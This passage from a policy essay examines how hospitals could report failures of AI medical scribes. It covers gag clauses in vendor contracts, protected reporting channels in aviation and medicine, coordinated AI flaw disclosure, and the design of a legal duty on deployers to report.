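Some of the terms may be harder to enforce than they appear. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that AI companies probably own no copyright in their models' outputs, or even in the models' numerical weights. Federal copyright law can override contract terms that restrict copying material nobody owns. They also found that no model developer had sued for damages or a court order to enforce its terms of use, although some platforms had suspended accounts.

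Their argument is strongest against terms that forbid customers from training a competing model on the outputs. It is weaker for a hospital that wants to share a confidential fault notice, because the supplier would be protecting a secret rather than an output that can't be copyrighted. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), which they discuss, the court also distinguished standard terms imposed on millions of users from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. A hospital's signed contract looks more like the negotiated kind.

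An unenforceable term can still deter customers. Henderson and Lemley note that companies may comply to avoid expensive litigation, that providers can cut off access, and that the terms may discourage good-faith research. A law that forbids suppliers from offering gag clauses is therefore likely to work better than one that leaves each customer to challenge them.

### Why suppliers want secrecy

Suppliers have some good reasons to want control over what customers publish. Network Associates argued that its products changed often, so a test of an old version could mislead buyers. AI models change too, sometimes without a new name. Tests can also be poor, and an AI scribe's measured error rate depends so heavily on the reviewer's standard that a hostile or careless tester could make almost any scribe look very inaccurate.

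Confidentiality can also increase the flow of information. A provider may warn deployers about a suspected defect before it is sure of the cause, because it trusts them not to publish the warning. If deployers could publish everything, the provider might wait longer or say less. This is a serious objection to a broad ban on confidentiality terms, since the provider often knows more about a defect than any deployer does.

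A narrower rule could address most of these concerns. It would void contract terms that restrict customers from sharing their own observations or reporting to safety authorities, but would still protect source code and early warnings from publication. The rule could require customers that publish a test to state the product's version, the date and the method, and the supplier could publish a reply. Suppliers could still sue over false statements, as they can under the Consumer Review Fairness Act.

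### Channels that protect the reporter

Even without a gag clause, a hospital may fear lawsuits from patients or a dispute with its vendor. Protected reporting channels, which exist in aviation and medicine, can reduce these fears by hiding who made a report or limiting how others may use it. For AI, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that sends one report to several developers, databases and security agencies.

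| Channel | Protection for the reporter | What the public doesn't see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | Usually no fine or licence suspension for an accidental violation; no protection for accidents or crimes | Names of people and airlines, and exact dates |
| Patient safety organisations | Patients' lawyers generally can't obtain the report or use it in court | The report itself; only findings without identifying details may come out |
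| Voluntary reports to the FDA | The agency and manufacturers hide the reporter's identity, with three exceptions | Names of the reporter, their institution and the patient |
| FLARE-AI | No legal immunity; reporters can stay anonymous | Depends on where the reporter sends the report |

NASA has run the aviation reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. Pilots might not confess mistakes to the FAA because it can punish them, so NASA receives the reports and removes identifying details before anyone else sees them. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty if the FAA has found no violation by that pilot in the previous five years.

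The system has received more than two million reports, so people in aviation are willing to use it. The number of reports doesn't show how much safer they made flying, because aircraft and training improved over the same period. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI incident databases lack the specialist investigators that aviation has. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that operators, regulators and investigators must be separate, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them.

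NASA's system offers little protection against the lawsuits that hospitals fear. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 addresses them more directly. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation, a body listed by the federal health department. The analysis is then generally privileged, though the patient can still obtain the medical record with the false drug in it. The organisation can compare reports from many hospitals and warn its members about a pattern. The health department's inspector general reported in 2019 that 59% of the general hospitals in Medicare worked with such an organisation.

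The 2005 Act has two weaknesses for AI failures. It doesn't override a contract that demands greater confidentiality, so a scribe vendor could still forbid the hospital to share its fault notices with the organisation. The privilege also generally doesn't cover records that another law requires the hospital to keep. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court ruled on that basis that patients could obtain certain incident reports. A new duty to report AI failures could therefore remove the protection that made hospitals willing to analyse them, unless the new law included its own protection.

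The FDA's protection for reporters is simpler. In *Protecting the Identities of Reporters of Adverse Events and Patients* (1995), the agency barred itself and manufacturers from revealing who had sent a voluntary report about a drug, biological product or medical device. The public can read the rest of the report. The reporter's identity can be disclosed if a court orders it in a malpractice case between the patient and the reporter, or if both agree in writing. Patients can obtain reports about themselves, with other people's names removed.

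The rule covers only voluntary reports. Several commenters asked the FDA to extend it to mandatory ones, and one warned that the difference could discourage hospitals from complying. The agency declined, saying it assumed that those with a legal duty to report were complying. Its own comparison two years earlier had suggested otherwise. Lawmakers who add a reporting duty for AI shouldn't assume that those it covers will comply.

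### Who loses when reports are secret

Because of these protections, a patient may never learn that the hospital found a pattern of errors, and a hospital comparing scribes may not learn which one to avoid. But a reporting channel can name the product while keeping the reporter's identity confidential. NASA's public reports usually give the type of aircraft but leave out the airline. An AI channel could similarly publish the scribe's name and version and the type of error, but leave out the hospital.

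*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends replacing written descriptions with broad categories to protect privacy, but losing that much detail would make the reports less useful. Another hospital couldn't tell from a category such as "wrong medication" whether the scribe misheard a drug name or made one up. Staff at the reporting body could instead write a short description without identifying details.

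### Reporting flaws in AI systems

Proposals for disclosing AI flaws borrow the software security practice of giving the vendor time to repair a flaw before telling the public. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) extends this practice to any unexpected behaviour outside a model's defined purpose and scope. A nonexistent drug in a model's output would count, even though it isn't a security flaw.

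In 2025, Longpre's group proposed standard flaw reports, legal protection for good-faith researchers and a centre to coordinate disclosure. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such a centre could work. Companies would subscribe to tags, so Meta could receive every report tagged with one of its models. A scribe vendor could subscribe to the model it builds on and learn of an error found by a rival's customer. This would work only if the customer knew which model its scribe used, and many hospitals may not.

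Existing channels do this poorly. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 of them and found that eight coordinated with other organisations, nine allowed public disclosure and only three accepted anonymous reports. They saw little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness.

FLARE-AI requires answers to only six questions and lets reporters choose who receives the result. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, but none of those organisations was a hospital. The designers haven't yet tested whether the tool increases reporting. They describe legal protection for researchers as essential, but software can't provide it. A safe harbour written for outside researchers may not cover a pharmacist who finds a failure during ordinary work, so lawmakers would need to include customers explicitly.

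A reporting channel can at least make it less risky for a deployer, such as a hospital, to warn others about AI failures. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommends anonymous reporting for this reason, and such reporting doesn't require anyone to pay the deployer.

### A duty on deployers to report

A legal duty to report overrides a confidentiality clause for the reports it requires, and lets the hospital tell an angry vendor that it had no choice. But American hospitals have a poor record of reporting device injuries, which they are legally required to report, and this shows that a duty alone isn't enough.

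A badly designed reporting duty could also produce far too many reports. If 31.3% of notes contained a failure, as in the three-scribe audit, a hospital with 1,000 consultations a day would have to report about 313 notes daily, which would take about 52 hours of staff time at ten minutes each. Most reports would concern small errors, and a regulator could easily miss the false nifedipine entry among them.

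Lawmakers could require a prompt report only when a failure caused serious harm or nearly did. Other failures could go into a quarterly summary of how many notes were checked and how many had errors. The regulator could then calculate an error rate, which it can't do from individual reports alone. Small clinics could check a sample of fixed size, so they wouldn't have to check more notes as consultations increased.

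Duplicate reports are a smaller problem. If the hospital, the scribe vendor and the model provider all report the same event, a database could count it three times. A shared incident number would fix this. Reports of the same defect from 50 hospitals aren't duplicates in this sense, because they show how far the defect has spread.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead companies to under-report. A regulator can receive the full report and publish a shorter one, but the published report should still include the product's version and a description of the failure. Companies could withhold both under the American crash-reporting order.

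Security also requires some secrecy. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason FLARE-AI doesn't store reports. A regulator has to store them, but it could restrict access to reports of exploitable flaws until the supplier has repaired the flaws.

The most serious objection to a reporting duty is that it may discourage hospitals from looking for failures, since a hospital that never checks its scribe's notes has nothing to report. Lawmakers could require a minimum amount of checking and promise not to punish hospitals for honest mistakes that they report. European aviation law already combines mandatory reporting with this kind of protection, and it also requires identifying details to be removed. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites this law as proof that mandatory reporting and protection are compatible, and suggests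 a similar approach for the AI Act.

American medical device law has another protection that an AI law could copy. In most private lawsuits, nobody can use a hospital's mandatory report as evidence unless the hospital knew that the information in it was false. Hospitals still under-reported, so this protection is unlikely to be enough without training, inspections and feedback on what the regulator did with each report.

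The table shows how each remedy would affect the possible reasons for a hospital's silence.

| Reason for silence | Contract carve-out | Rule voiding gag clauses | Protected channel | Duty to report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody noticed the failure | Little effect | Helps slightly if more hospitals publish tests | Helps if it sends alerts about what to look for | Helps only if hospitals must also check |
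| Staff blamed something else | Little effect | Little effect | Helps if analysts can spot a pattern | Helps if the form asks about AI |
| Fear of patients' lawsuits | Protects an indemnity, if there is one | Little effect | Helps if the law makes reports privileged | Helps if courts can't use the report |
| Dependence on the supplier | Bans retaliation, which is hard to prove | Helps if the rule also bans retaliation | Helps if it hides the hospital's name | Gives the hospital an excuse to report |
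| Nowhere to report | No effect | No effect | Solves the problem | Solves it if the law names a recipient |
| The contract forbids it | Solves it for customers that obtain the clause | Solves it for the statements covered | No effect unless the law also overrides the contract | Solves it for required reports only |
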